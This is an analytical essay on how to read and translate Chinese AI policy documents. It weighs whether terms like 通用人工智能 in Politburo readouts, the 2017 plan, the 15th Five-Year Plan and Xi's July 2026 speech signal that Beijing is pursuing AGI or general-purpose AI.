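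Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, searched for precedents for the wording of Xi's speech. The leadership had never described AI's risks as "unprecedented" before, they found, and the phrase about monitoring, early warning and emergency response was also new in that form. But ethics guidelines from 2021 and the revised National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 mentioned similar mechanisms, and in 2024 the Central Committee's Third Plenum had called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety. They concluded that the speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's position.

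The two sides agree about almost all the facts. Singer compares the readout with Xi's own earlier statements, and it does stand out among them. Wagner and Zhou compare it with everything the party-state had already published and find most of the content there. These precedents don't refute Singer. If drafters took a mechanism from a set of ethics guidelines and put it in a Politburo readout, the idea moved into a more authoritative document, as we would expect if the leadership had come to care more about it.

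Wagner and Zhou also point out that the readout has an entire paragraph on safety, which is unusual in a text of this rank. This is true but easy to overrate, because the paragraph is only two sentences long. The 2018 readout also has two sentences on risk, law and ethics, which are slightly longer in English but sit inside a paragraph about public services and government. The drafters of the later readout gave the subject a more visible place and a larger share of a shorter text, but not more words.

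The wording changed more than the length. In 2018 Xi asked for research into potential risks. In 2025 he wanted systems to detect problems and respond to them, and he wanted the rules written faster. The later wording suggests that he expected something to go wrong, but he did not name a technology or describe a scenario. Wagner and Zhou note that existing regulations deal mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while some standards bodies and security experts discuss risks as serious as existential threats. They think it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered such threats. The Politburo could have approved the same paragraph whether it was worried about deepfakes and uncensored chatbots or about superintelligence.

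"Unprecedented" translates two different Chinese expressions. Xi called the opportunities 前所未有, roughly "never before existing", and the risks 前所未遇, "never before encountered", and English translators used one word for both. Wang lists such pairing among the identifying marks of a set phrase, which often reconciles competing priorities by insisting on both. Quoting only the half about risks makes Xi sound more worried than he did.

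Singer also traced Xi's description of AI as a potential "international public good" to statements by international groups of scientists, in particular one signed in Venice in 2024. But the phrase is not distinctive enough to show that safety researchers' ideas had reached Xi. Kevin Neville, another contributor to DigiChina's discussion, thought it fitted China's broader diplomacy, and Xi's later use of the term supports this reading. In July 2026 Xi described China as a provider of international public goods in AI, and gave as examples a United Nations resolution, a plan for training people in developing countries and a new international organisation.

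The evidence suggests that by April 2025 the leadership wanted officials to pay more attention to the risks of AI and to prepare for incidents. The readout is weak evidence of a new belief about how powerful AI will become.

### The clause on general AI in the Five-Year Plan

Nearly a year later, a similar argument arose over a phrase in the 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026. The phrase, 探索通用人工智能发展路径 ("explore development paths for general AI"), ends a sentence that encourages innovation in multimodal AI, agents, embodied intelligence (such as robots) and swarm intelligence.

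The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* brought the clause to English-speaking readers who worry about AI risk. The author thought that half a sentence in a 140-page document suggested the drafters did not understand what AGI would mean, but called it "concerning nonetheless". A commenter replied that the same Chinese term had appeared in the country's AI plans since 2017 and was arguably better translated as "general-purpose AI", and the author conceded that this changed things.

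The author later made a better argument, after talking to the person who had first pointed out the clause. The 2017 document was not a Five-Year Plan. A Five-Year Plan sets the country's priorities, and provincial leaders' promotions usually depend on meeting them, so the clause would commit resources in a way that the 2017 document had not. The author expected more concrete policy documents within months. The commenter agreed that the term was ambiguous and predicted misunderstandings in both directions.

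The reply about genre is correct but incomplete. A Five-Year Plan should be compared with the previous Five-Year Plan, and if the clause is new to the series, its inclusion has some significance even if the term is old. But the promotion argument depends on what the plan requires officials to do. The clause requires them to "explore", and it is hard to see how a provincial governor could fail to do that, whereas he could miss the AI Plus programme's adoption target of 70 per cent.

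The plan gives stronger instructions elsewhere. It calls for "decisive breakthroughs" in core technologies, and Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute noticed the military metaphor "storm heavily fortified positions". Both phrases appear in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), where Triolo also mentions that the plan uses "explore" for building very large AI computing clusters. Such clusters are real and expensive, so the plan doesn't reserve "explore" for fanciful subjects. The verb seems to mean that the state permits and may fund attempts at something without promising to achieve it. It isn't an escalation either, since the Politburo had already called for developing general AI in April 2023.

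The clause's position is harder to interpret. General AI comes last in the sentence, so it could be an afterthought or the distant goal towards which the other technologies lead. It also has its own verb, although the drafters could have added it as a fifth item to the list of technologies in which to encourage innovation. The most likely explanation is that they saw it as less mature and thought researchers still had to find a way to develop it.

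Costigan argues that the clause's reference to "pathways" implies a goal some years off. She notes that the government's annual work report, issued at the same time, left out general AI, which she says "isn't pressing enough to be included in the one-year plan". Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so the original could equally mean a single path, but her argument depends only on officials thinking that a path has yet to be found. Triolo, in the same collection, translates the term as artificial general intelligence and presents it as a sign of the plan's ambition. On either translation, the verb makes the clause an endorsement of research, not a declaration that China will build AGI by 2030.

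Chorzempa also counted mentions of AI and found 52 in the new plan, against six in the 2021 plan. Wang's objection to word frequencies from a single text does not apply here, because Chorzempa compared two documents in the same series. A rise that large is good evidence that AI has become a higher priority, but it is not evidence about general AI, since nearly all the mentions concern other things.

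### Xi's speech of July 2026

On 17 July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The government published the full text in Chinese and English, so outsiders can for once read Xi's words rather than a summary. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI*, Xi (2026) refers to the technology only as 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence") and does not mention general AI, superintelligence or large models.

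Xi comes closest to the subject in a series of rhetorical questions. In the official English, the first is how to get along with "thinking machines". The Chinese is closer to "when machines begin to think", the wording in Xi's *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a machine translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism. The official English loses the sense of something starting to happen. A speechwriter's flourish is poor evidence of what Xi expects, but he was at least willing to raise the idea in front of foreign leaders.

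Xi also told the audience that the steam engine, electricity and the internet had each transformed society, then described AI as part of a new technological revolution. The two study-session readouts include the phrase about a new revolution but not the comparison with steam. That comparison is probably the best evidence in these texts that Xi believes in transformative AI, or at least wants the world to think he does, though he could make it without believing in AGI.

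Xi was more explicit about human control than he had been in 2025. He said that AI should be a "trusted tool for humanity" and that countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also referred to AI's "inherent and secondary risks", which appears to distinguish dangers within the systems from those that follow from their use. Near the end, he called for constantly refining measures to "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). The Chinese expression does not specify who would lose control of what, and by itself could mean that AI development as a whole gets out of hand. But given the earlier line about human control, it is natural to read it as including AI systems that people can no longer direct.

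None of this wording is in the 2025 readout, where the nearest equivalent is the single word "controllable". Xi repeated that readout's phrase about technological monitoring, risk warning and emergency response almost exactly, which suggests that it had become a set phrase. But he no longer described the risks as unprecedented. He now applied that word to the pace of innovation, and paired AI's great opportunities with only "challenges to governance". An analyst who had followed only the word "unprecedented" since 2025 would conclude that Xi had become less worried, but following only the word "control" would suggest that he had become more worried.

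The difference in audience accounts for some of these changes. *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony of the 2026 World AI* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a group photograph with heads of state, government and international organisations. Xi was speaking to them as China's president, and he did not mention chips, self-reliance or the ambition to gain an advantage, all of which he had raised with the Politburo. Instead, he complained about countries that stretch the idea of national security, and compared AI's development to a symphony. Leaving chips out of this speech does not show that he had lost interest in them.

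The same allowance applies to the passages on control. A leader who wants to found an international AI organisation in Shanghai has good reason to sound responsible about AI, whatever he privately expects from it. The fair comparison is with what Xi had earlier told foreign audiences, beginning with the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he mentions in the speech. Any phrase he had already used with them is not new evidence of his views. Xi used stronger language in the parts addressed to every country, but returned to the old formula of safe, reliable and controllable AI when he turned to what China does at home. The stronger language would be much better evidence of concern if it appeared in a Politburo readout or a State Council plan, whose readers are Chinese officials who have to act on it.

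Second-hand accounts can misreport the speech, so comparisons should use the text itself. The Nation's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026) reported that Xi compared AI to a horse that needs a rider and wanted to stop autonomous systems from operating beyond "meaningful human control", an expression familiar from debates about autonomous weapons. Xi did compare AI to a fine horse, which should run both fast and steadily, but he didn't mention a rider or autonomous systems.

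Even the official English version departs from the Chinese. It has Xi saying that China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". In Chinese, he said that China gives equal weight to development and safety/security (发展和安全并重), another of the paired formulas. The English version leaves out the equal weight given to development, which makes the policy sound more cautious than it does in Chinese.

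## Translating the terms on which the claim rests

The claim that Beijing is pursuing AGI depends heavily on one term, 通用人工智能, which appears in the Politburo readout of April 2023 and again in the Five-Year Plan. 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means general, common or suitable for all purposes. A translator can therefore write "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine as capable as people, or "general-purpose AI", which describes chatbots already on sale. Chinese writers can use the term without choosing between these meanings, and many seem to have done so.

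### Two readings of 通用人工智能

The Chinese term 通用人工智能 began as a name for AGI, according to the history that William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, of the Georgetown research centre CSET, gave Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat. Ben Goertzel, an advocate of AGI who spent years in China, popularised the English term in the early 2000s, and his colleague Pei Wang proposed the Chinese one for the same idea. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, literally "general artificial intelligence", but he kept "AGI" because he feared that people would misconstrue "GAI".

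Hannas and Chang think the Chinese term still means AGI. Their team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and finds that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. They want to settle the issue and turn to China's actual approach to AGI. Scientific writing supports them well. Miao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence*, follow the Chinese term with "Artificial general intelligence, AGI", and the University of Hong Kong's glossary for interpreters treats the two as equivalents in its entry *artificial general intelligence (AGI)*. The state also funds people who use the term in an ambitious sense. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes state-funded institutes that are seeking a route to AGI by having algorithms learn in real surroundings.

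The case for translating 通用人工智能 as "general-purpose AI" starts with how officials use 通用. In the Chinese text of the 2017 plan, the word describes chips, software and technical standards that serve many users. On this reading, 通用人工智能 is AI that is not tied to one task. CSET's own translators adopted this reading in January 2025, in a note to Yuan's *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an interview they had published in English. They wrote that Chinese authors usually mean "a broadly capable form of AI" and not one that resembles human cognition. A slide deck by CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, fits this reading. It introduces the "general AI industry" with figures for the large language model market, which CCID expects to grow by 79.8 per cent a year. The deck therefore applies the term to products already on sale.

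The two sides are partly describing different texts. Hannas and Chang's "thousands" of documents do not show how the State Council uses the term, because scientists may use it differently from officials. The translators' generalisation has the opposite weakness, and it fails for the interview they attached it to, where "general-purpose AI" is a poor name for what the speaker describes. Zhu Songchun, the professor who asked for a national AGI programme in 2023, told Yuan that general AI must be able to complete unlimited tasks, notice for itself what needs doing, and act on its own values instead of being driven by data. His institute tests for it with a method inspired by developmental tests for infants.

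通用人工智能 ("general AI") has at least three possible readings. The philosopher Yan Hongxiu, in *论通用人工智能之"通"* ("On the 'general' in general AI"), separates AI that is not confined to one field from AI that resembles human intelligence. Washington is worried about a third kind, AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A system might reach that level without thinking like a person, and a system modelled on a child's mind might fall far short of it. When CSET's translators say that "AGI" implies human-like cognition, they reject Zhu's sense of the term but leave open whether Chinese writers mean human-level performance.

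### The Politburo's sentence and its explanations

On 28 April 2023 the Politburo met to review the economy. After some lines on electric vehicles, charging stations and energy storage, its readout includes the sentence "要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险". *Does China care about AGI?* (Chan, 2026) at one point calls the meeting a study session on AI, which makes the sentence seem more important than it was.

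Journalists and analysts soon translated the phrase into English in different ways. CGTN, the state's international broadcaster, used "general artificial intelligence" in *China to speed up high-quality development, deepen opening-up in economic work* (2023). Jiang and Feng of the South China Morning Post chose "AGI" in *China's leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks*. ChinaTalk translated the phrase as "general artificial intelligence" but headlined the item "Xi Talks AGI".

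| Version | Verb for developing it | The term | Verb for preventing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 重视 | 通用人工智能 | 重视 |
| Heide | "importance should be attached" | "general artificial intelligence" | "importance should be attached" |
| CGTN | "attach importance to" | "general artificial intelligence" | "pay attention to" |
| ChinaTalk | "attention must be given" | "general artificial intelligence" | "prioritizing" |
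| Jiang and Feng | "pay attention to" | "AGI" | "take … into account" |

The drafters used the same verb for development and for risk, and only Heide's translation repeats it. The others varied the verb, as English style encourages, and so implied a ranking that the drafters had not made. ChinaTalk's version suggests that the Politburo cared more about risk than development, and the Post's suggests the opposite. Jiang and Feng also reported that the leaders had publicly expressed concern about risks from AGI, but the Chinese sentence does not specify the risks or their source. Earlier that month the internet regulator had drafted rules to keep chatbots from producing subversive or pornographic content, and the Politburo could easily have had those dangers in mind.

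Two texts from the same month show how people in China were using the term. *关于我国人工智能发展现状的分析和建议* ("Analysis and suggestions on the state of China's AI"), a Peking University memo of 12 April, describes general AI built on large language models as increasingly likely to become a reality. On the day of the meeting, the brokerage Zheshang Securities (2023) told investors that general AI, "(AGI)", chiefly meant machines that think like people and do many kinds of work as people do. That definition is close to AGI, but the sectors the brokerage recommended watching were smart cars, home appliances, care for the elderly and four similar ones.

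In ChinaTalk's invented debate, *Is China racing to develop AGI?*, the Skeptic suggests that the Politburo was mostly thinking of large language models, since ChatGPT had come out only months before. The Believer replies that AGI was almost all anyone was talking about, so the leaders must have discussed human-level AI. Both could be right, because ChatGPT was a general-purpose product that many people also saw as a step towards AGI, and the drafters had little reason to separate the two in the spring of 2023.

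Party-controlled newspapers then explained the term. Heide quotes the Economic Daily, which defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". A general-purpose tool would not need autonomy or creativity, but the definition does not mention human-level performance.

The more important explanation came in People's Daily a couple of months after the meeting, under a headline that repeated the Politburo's words, 重视通用人工智能发展. The Skeptic and Chan both cite this article as proof that the Politburo meant general-purpose AI, because it contrasts 通用 (general) AI with 专用 (specialised) AI, which can do only specific tasks. But this proves very little, because English-speaking researchers explain AGI by contrasting it with "narrow" AI, and a writer who meant AGI would have drawn the same contrast.

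The passage Chan quotes fits poorly with his own reading. According to the article, general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能). It can learn from one case and apply the lesson to others "as people do" (像人一样), and it can draw on past experience to solve new problems creatively. People who cite the article for the modest reading tend to mention its contrast between general and specialised AI but omit these lines.

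The strong reading also has to leave things out. The article's example is a system that takes in text, images and speech and combines them, which the most advanced models were beginning to do in 2023. "As people do" describes how the system learns and doesn't imply that it would equal people at everything. The quoted passage gives no date, doesn't mention AI that surpasses people and doesn't suggest that China must get there first. ChinaTalk calls the article an op-ed. If an individual signed it, it shows how editors allowed one writer to explain the Politburo's meaning, not how the Politburo itself would explain it.

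Together, the explanations describe something more ambitious than general-purpose AI and vaguer than AGI. "General AI" is an accurate translation here, though an unsatisfying one. The sentence shows that the leadership had noticed the new systems and wanted officials to take them seriously, but it is weak evidence that anyone in the Politburo expected machines to match human abilities.

### One phrase in the 2017 plan

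The 2017 plan contains the full term once, in a box of topics for basic research. The last topic under the first of the box's eight items, "big data intelligence theory", is 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论. Chan translates this as "data-driven AGI mathematical models and theories". The standard English version, DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), has "data-driven common AI data models and theories". The second "data" is a mistake, since 数学 means mathematics. An analyst who searched the English text for "AGI" would not find the phrase.

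DigiChina's "common" may reflect another way to parse the phrase, in which 通用 describes the models and the topic is general mathematical models of AI. The drafters used 通用 this way a few lines later, when they asked for common computing paradigms for swarm intelligence, but there they put it immediately before "computing paradigms". By the same pattern, general mathematical models of AI would be 人工智能通用数学模型, with 通用 in the middle. The word order therefore slightly favours the fixed term. So does the setting, because one would expect a list of research topics to use the term in the scientists' sense.

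The commenter who preferred "general-purpose AI" in reply to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* relied on an article whose title states that the 2017 plan did not include a goal of building AGI. The title is right however the phrase is translated. The State Council's goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030 include world-leading AI theory and a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan by 2030, but not general AI. Even if the phrase in the box does mean AGI, the State Council was asking for research into the mathematics of AGI, as one topic in a list that ends with "etc." (等). That would be weak evidence that someone involved in the drafting thought AGI was possible.

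The plan's boldest sentence about machine intelligence calls for "hybrid enhanced intelligence" whose learning and thinking would approach or exceed the human level (接近或超过人类智能水平). It does not use the term 通用人工智能 (AGI), so an analyst searching for that term would miss it. The research box puts "human in the loop" systems first under this heading, along with coordination between brains and machines, so the sentence is about people and machines working together. Quoting it without "hybrid" would misrepresent it and could make it look like evidence that China was already aiming at AGI in 2017.

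### Telling the senses apart

Since the term is ambiguous, analysts have to look at the text around it. The quickest check is whether the writer adds the Latin letters "AGI", as DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng did in 2024 when he named it as the company's goal. A writer who uses the acronym has at least encountered the foreign discussion. But the acronym has spread too widely to be a reliable guide to what a writer means. Qian, in *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai. The economists Jiang and Wang (2026) use the acronym throughout *通用人工智能技术外溢的经济学分析* ("An economic analysis of general AI's technology spillovers") and say that it mainly means machine learning or neural networks. The PLA Daily writers applied it to existing language models.

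Such a marker is weak evidence of what a writer means. Suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten writers who mean human-level AI add the acronym, and that six in ten who mean large language models do too. The acronym is then only 1.5 times as likely to appear when a writer means human-level AI as when they mean large language models (a likelihood ratio of 1.5). The absence of the acronym from a government document tells us even less, since the 2017 plan, for example, contains no foreign abbreviation except "5G".

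A definition is much better evidence. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described AGI as a system with people's general cognitive abilities and distinguished it from the superintelligence he expects to follow, so his meaning is clear. But analysts can go wrong by applying a definition from one text to another. Wu's definition, for example, is no guide to what the State Council means. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* reports that Chinese companies often have no shared definition even internally. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found laboratories defining AGI as "smart enough to do human work", which would transform an economy but is a looser standard than Wu's. The philosopher Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔* ("The complex faces of general AI"), finds no consistent definition among technical writers either, and urges policymakers to examine the competing ways of talking about AGI.

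What a writer contrasts general AI with can also help show which sense is meant. Most writers contrast it with specialised AI, which fits either sense. A contrast with today's models is more revealing. Zhu told Yuan that people were wrong to equate general AI with big data, big computing power and large models, so he must mean something else. Similarly, *通用人工智能是发展AI的主要方向吗?* ("Is AGI the main direction for developing AI?"), an article of August 2026, asks when general AI will arrive and whether current machine learning can produce it, so the term there must refer to something that doesn't exist yet.

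The last thing to check is what the officials who use the term plan to do and fund. Beijing's 2023 measures on general AI deal mostly with computing power, data and large models. Chan notes that the same is true of ordinary AI policy and concludes that the city used "general AI" and "AI" almost interchangeably. This is largely right, though he leaves out the measures' support for other routes to general systems and for aligning AI with human intentions.

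Zhu's institute is a harder case. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence's brochure (2026) lists a state key laboratory, run jointly with Peking University since 2023, and a training programme that the education ministry supports. It also records the city's 2024 work report mentioning Tong Tong, a simulated girl whom the institute calls the world's first "general intelligent person" (通用智能人). Public money therefore supports research into general AI in Zhu's demanding sense. The officials who approved it may have shared that idea of general AI, or they may have thought they were funding a better chatbot.

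When these checks conflict, the translation should stay neutral, because the choice of English term can persuade readers without evidence. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, Matthew Johnson writes that local governments piloted AGI initiatives from 2020 and that Shanghai had classified AGI subfields by April 2025. Replacing "AGI" with "general-purpose AI" in both places leaves the facts unchanged but makes them much less dramatic. Johnson may still be right about Beijing's strategy, but he needs evidence that supports his claim under either translation.

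### Strong AI, superintelligence and large models

Other Chinese terms are somewhat clearer. 强人工智能 is "strong AI", a term the philosopher John Searle introduced for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would really have a mind. Chinese scientists often use it for AGI. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) puts "(AGI)" after it in the abstract. The paper also keeps something of Searle's sense, because it lists an uncontrollable "autonomous consciousness" (自主意识) among the sources of danger. The words "also known as strong AI" in People's Daily are therefore the best textual evidence that the official sense of general AI goes beyond general-purpose tools, though a journalist may have copied them from a textbook without much thought.

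超级智能 means "superintelligence", and Wu used a longer form, 超级人工智能, with the English abbreviation ASI. A keyword search for the shorter form returns a false positive in the 2017 plan, which lists a "大规模超级智能计算支撑环境" among its platforms. DigiChina translates this as "large-scale super intelligent computing support environments". The item next to it is AI supercomputing centres, so the drafters evidently wanted very large computers for AI and were not planning a superintelligence.

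通用大模型 means a general-purpose large model, as opposed to one built for a single industry. Here 通用 cannot mean human-level, because companies already sell these models. If an author uses this term and 通用人工智能 interchangeably, "general-purpose AI" is probably the right translation of both.

### Safety and security

安全 covers both "safety" and "security", so when an English translation distinguishes between them, the translator has supplied the distinction. In DigiChina's translation of the 2017 plan, AI should develop in a "safe, reliable, and controllable" way, while its applications should be "secure and controllable". The State Council wanted the ability to carry out AI "security assessment" and warned of "safety risks". The Chinese text uses 安全 in all four places. The translation also describes AI giving early warning about "social security operations", which could suggest pensions, but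 the Chinese refers to the safe running of infrastructure and society.

Counting mentions of "AI safety" in translated documents therefore mostly measures translators' habits. English wording can also hide discussion of AI safety. A 2021 paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, including Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, uses "security risks" in its English title. But the paper is about models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and machines beyond human control, and it proposes remedies that include giving AGI human values. English-speaking researchers would call all of this AI safety. Someone searching Chinese journals for that phrase in English could miss one of the papers most relevant to what a Politburo lecturer thought about AGI.

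An analyst can work out what 安全 means in a text by finding out what the writer thinks could go wrong, and who or what would cause it. The word means security when the threat comes from hostile states or hackers, and safety when it comes from a system that malfunctions or escapes control. Chinese officials often have disorder in mind as well. Under Beijing's 2023 measures, models with "social mobilisation capabilities" (社会动员能力) must pass a regulator's assessment, which Heide explains as a rule for models that could sway public opinion on a large scale. The same measures encourage research on aligning AI with human intentions. Quoting only one of these provisions as Beijing's policy on 安全 would be misleading.

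The 2017 plan is unusually explicit about the dangers of AI. In the section on supervising AI 安全, the Chinese text tells officials to concentrate on employment in the near term and social ethics in the long term, so as to keep AI within a "safe and controllable" range (安全可控). The dangers named in this passage are lost jobs and damaged morals, although "controllable" can look like a reference to losing control of intelligent machines.

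It is harder to tell whether Xi meant safety or security by 安全 in his remarks to the Politburo in April 2025. He wanted AI to develop in a 有益、安全、公平 direction, which Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025) translates as "beneficial, safe and fair". "Safe" is a reasonable translation alongside "beneficial" and "fair", but the Chinese would read just as naturally if Xi had been thinking about foreign chips or hostile propaganda. The text next to the phrase in the Zhejiang Department of Transport's copy of the readout doesn't show which he meant.

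### An international or a global public good

Xinhua's mistranslation of one adjective made a claim about Xi look stronger than it was. In the same remarks, Xi described AI as a potential 国际公共产品, an "international public good" that would benefit humanity. Xinhua's English report called it a "global" one, an error that the anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk noticed. AI safety researchers had been promoting the phrase "global public good". Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who has lectured at three study sessions, was lead author on a report that applied it to AI safety. It also appeared in an Oxford paper and in the Venice statement to which Singer traced Xi's wording. To a reader of Xinhua's English, Xi would have appeared to be repeating the researchers' phrase.

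The ChinaTalk contributor thought some influence was plausible but gave two reasons for caution. First, the researchers had called safety a public good, meaning protection from dangers that cross borders, whereas Xi was talking about AI itself, in a passage about spreading the technology to developing countries. Second, the contributor argued that 国际 ("international") suggests dealings between states, which may favour their friends, while 全球 ("global", literally "whole globe") suggests a single world.

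The point about safety is stronger, because Xi and the researchers were recommending different things. The difference between 国际 ("international") and 全球 ("global") seems too small to reveal a plan for a Chinese sphere of influence, but it matters for tracing where Xi's phrase came from. Without "global" and "safety", the two phrases share only "public good", an ordinary term in economics. Even that term has a different connotation in Chinese, because 产品 means "product", something that a country can make and supply to others.

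### Working rules

An analyst should keep the Chinese next to the English for any term the argument depends on. Johnson does this when he writes "AGI (通用人工智能)", so his readers can at least see that he has chosen a translation. If the term is ambiguous, it is worth checking whether the argument still holds with the other translation before publishing it.

Two independent translations are far better than one, because differences between them show which phrases to check against the Chinese. The slogan of the April 2025 session includes 突出应用导向, roughly "give prominence to applications". CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* has "highlight application-oriented approaches", while CSET has "be strongly oriented toward applications". Someone arguing that Beijing prefers applications to AGI would naturally quote CSET, but "strongly" is only the translator's way of conveying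 the verb. When two versions disagree, either the Chinese is ambiguous or one translator has made a mistake, and only someone who reads Chinese can tell which. Agreement is weaker evidence that a translation is right, since translators consult each other's work and follow the same conventions.

Quotations inside an argument need the same check as full translations. Johnson quotes Xi as urging the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI. The Chinese is 占领先机, which means to seize an early opportunity or get in first, and nothing in it means "decisive". The added word matters because the dispute is about whether China's leaders think AGI would give one country a decisive advantage.

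Official English translations are useful for finding a passage and for learning what Beijing wants foreigners to read. They are no more reliable than other translations as a guide to the Chinese text, as Xinhua's use of "global" shows. Some departures from the original may be deliberate, but most translation errors come from haste or habit, so an analyst who suspects a motive should check whether the same change appears in several texts.

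Machine translation hides the choice between possible translations of a term. The software renders 通用人工智能 as "AGI" or "general AI" without a translator's note, and may switch between them from one paragraph to the next. Searching the Chinese directly avoids this problem but can fail in other ways. For example, in the copy of the 2017 plan that the Chinese Institute of Certified Public Accountants posted online, a line break splits 通用人工智能, so a simple text search can miss the only place where the term appears.

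## Weighing mentions and omissions of general AI

Matthew Johnson's October 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation and Kyle Chan's *Does China care about AGI?* of February 2026 draw on much the same documents. Johnson collects the mentions of general AI, including indirect ones, and concludes that AGI has become central to Beijing's strategy. Chan notices how few mentions there are and concludes that Beijing is not focused on it. Both conclusions depend on an assumption about how often Chinese officials would write about AGI if their leaders cared about it, and neither Johnson nor Chan states that assumption.

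### Two readings of the same documents

Johnson argues that the Party has pursued both the invention of advanced AI and the spread of existing AI through the economy, as two "pillars" of one strategy. In his account, deployment brings growth and political legitimacy, while frontier research gives China control of key technologies and opens the way to AGI. He traces the research pillar from the State Council's 2017 plan, through Xi's 2018 call for scientists to enter uncharted territory, to local programmes with general AI in their names. A competition in Inner Mongolia in December 2023 drew more than 120 companies, and one in Anhui days later involved over 300 project teams. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a software centre for general AI in 2024. In April 2025 Shanghai issued a notice listing embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence as branches of general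 AI. Johnson argues that AI Plus then tied AGI to national targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He also treats the confidence of Alibaba's chief executive as a sign of what the Party-state believes.

Chan writes that Chinese and American policymakers have similar ideas of what is at stake in quantum computing, fusion and space, but not in AI. Many in Washington reason as if AGI were the atomic bomb, so that the first country to reach it would upend the balance of power. Chan finds nothing similar in Chinese policy. He thinks policymakers in Beijing see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, and he compares AI Plus to Internet Plus, a 2015 programme that spread the internet through the economy, noting that "Nobody 'won' the internet." He adds that people in China are less sure that current methods lead to AGI, and that they expect to catch up quickly if the United States gets there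 first. His evidence that they expect to catch up comes from scientists at a conference, so it does not show what the leadership expects. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly opens by calling the United States "obsessed" with the race to AGI.

| Text | Johnson | Chan |
|---|---|---|
| State Council plan, 2017 | Makes "generalizable intelligence" a "core research target and policy horizon" | Mentions AGI models and theories "once in passing" |
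| Study session, October 2018 | A blueprint that "presupposed AGI ambitions" without using the term | Not discussed |
| Politburo meeting, April 2023 | Not discussed | Uses the term, but People's Daily later explained it as general-purpose AI |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | The first systematic local policy to treat AGI as achievable | Ordinary AI policy under another name |
| Study session, April 2025 | A "tacit endorsement of AGI as an attainable horizon" | Xi "did not mention AGI" |
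| AI Plus Opinions, August 2025 | "Effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark" | "Makes no direct reference to AGI" |

Johnson and Chan hardly disagree about which words are in these texts, but each overlooks a text that bears on his argument. Johnson leaves out the April 2023 meeting, the only one of the three Politburo events in the table whose readout names general AI. It would have been his best evidence, but he writes instead that Xi's "next major intervention" after 2018 came in April 2025. Chan leaves out the 2018 session, where Xi spoke about frontier research more boldly than he has since.

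### Johnson's broad definition of AGI

Johnson's argument fails mainly because he uses "AGI" so broadly that it covers most of Chinese AI policy. He writes that the 2017 plan "defines" new-generation AI to include general AI models and theories, but the phrase he quotes is only one topic in a box of subjects for basic research. He combines it with another line from the plan, about AI with "strong generalization capabilities" (强泛化能力), and calls the result "generalizable intelligence". That second line does not use 通用 ("general"). 泛化 is the ordinary machine-learning term for how well a model handles data it did not see in training, which matters even for narrow systems such as spam filters. The State Council used it in a passage on machine learning, next to passages on brain-inspired and quantum computing.

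Johnson then contradicts himself. He quotes the 2017 plan's phrase, which contains 通用人工智能, but writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short of invoking" that term by name. The contradiction matters because the article is about AGI moving from an implicit aim to an explicit one. If the State Council had already named general AI in 2017, later documents that name it are not evidence of that movement. Johnson could still argue that officials came to use the term more often and in more important places, but he would need to compare texts of the same kind from different years.

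He also uses his supposed definition from 2017 to find AGI in texts that don't mention it. In his view, "new-generation AI" has included generalizable intelligence since the 2017 plan, so Xi was referring to it when he used the phrase in April 2025. He also thinks Xi's 2018 remarks presupposed AGI. But if a text counts as evidence that Beijing wants AGI whether or not it names AGI, no Chinese text about AI could count against his thesis, and so the texts can't support it either.

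The 2025 documents have a simpler explanation. In June the industry ministry told officials to plan for "general large models and industry-specific large models". General large models are general-purpose products already on sale, and the ministry wanted factories to use them. Johnson nevertheless concludes from the phrase that "AGI had been written into the operating system of national industrial strategy".

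He makes a similar mistake about the agents in the AI Plus Opinions, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. The State Council set its adoption targets for "new-generation intelligent terminals, agents and other applications" as a group. If agents meant AGI, the State Council would have told most of the country to adopt AGI by 2027. Chinese readers understood the target differently. *The Nation Sets the Tone for "AI Plus"* (2025), a Synced article for the technology industry, gave AI phones, AI computers and smart assistants as examples of the new devices, and customer-service platforms as an example of a business built on agents.

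The local competitions also fit the modest reading. Both were for "innovation applications" of general AI, and companies can't enter applications of a technology that nobody has built. The translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* similarly finds that much of Johnson's evidence fits general-purpose AI better than AGI.

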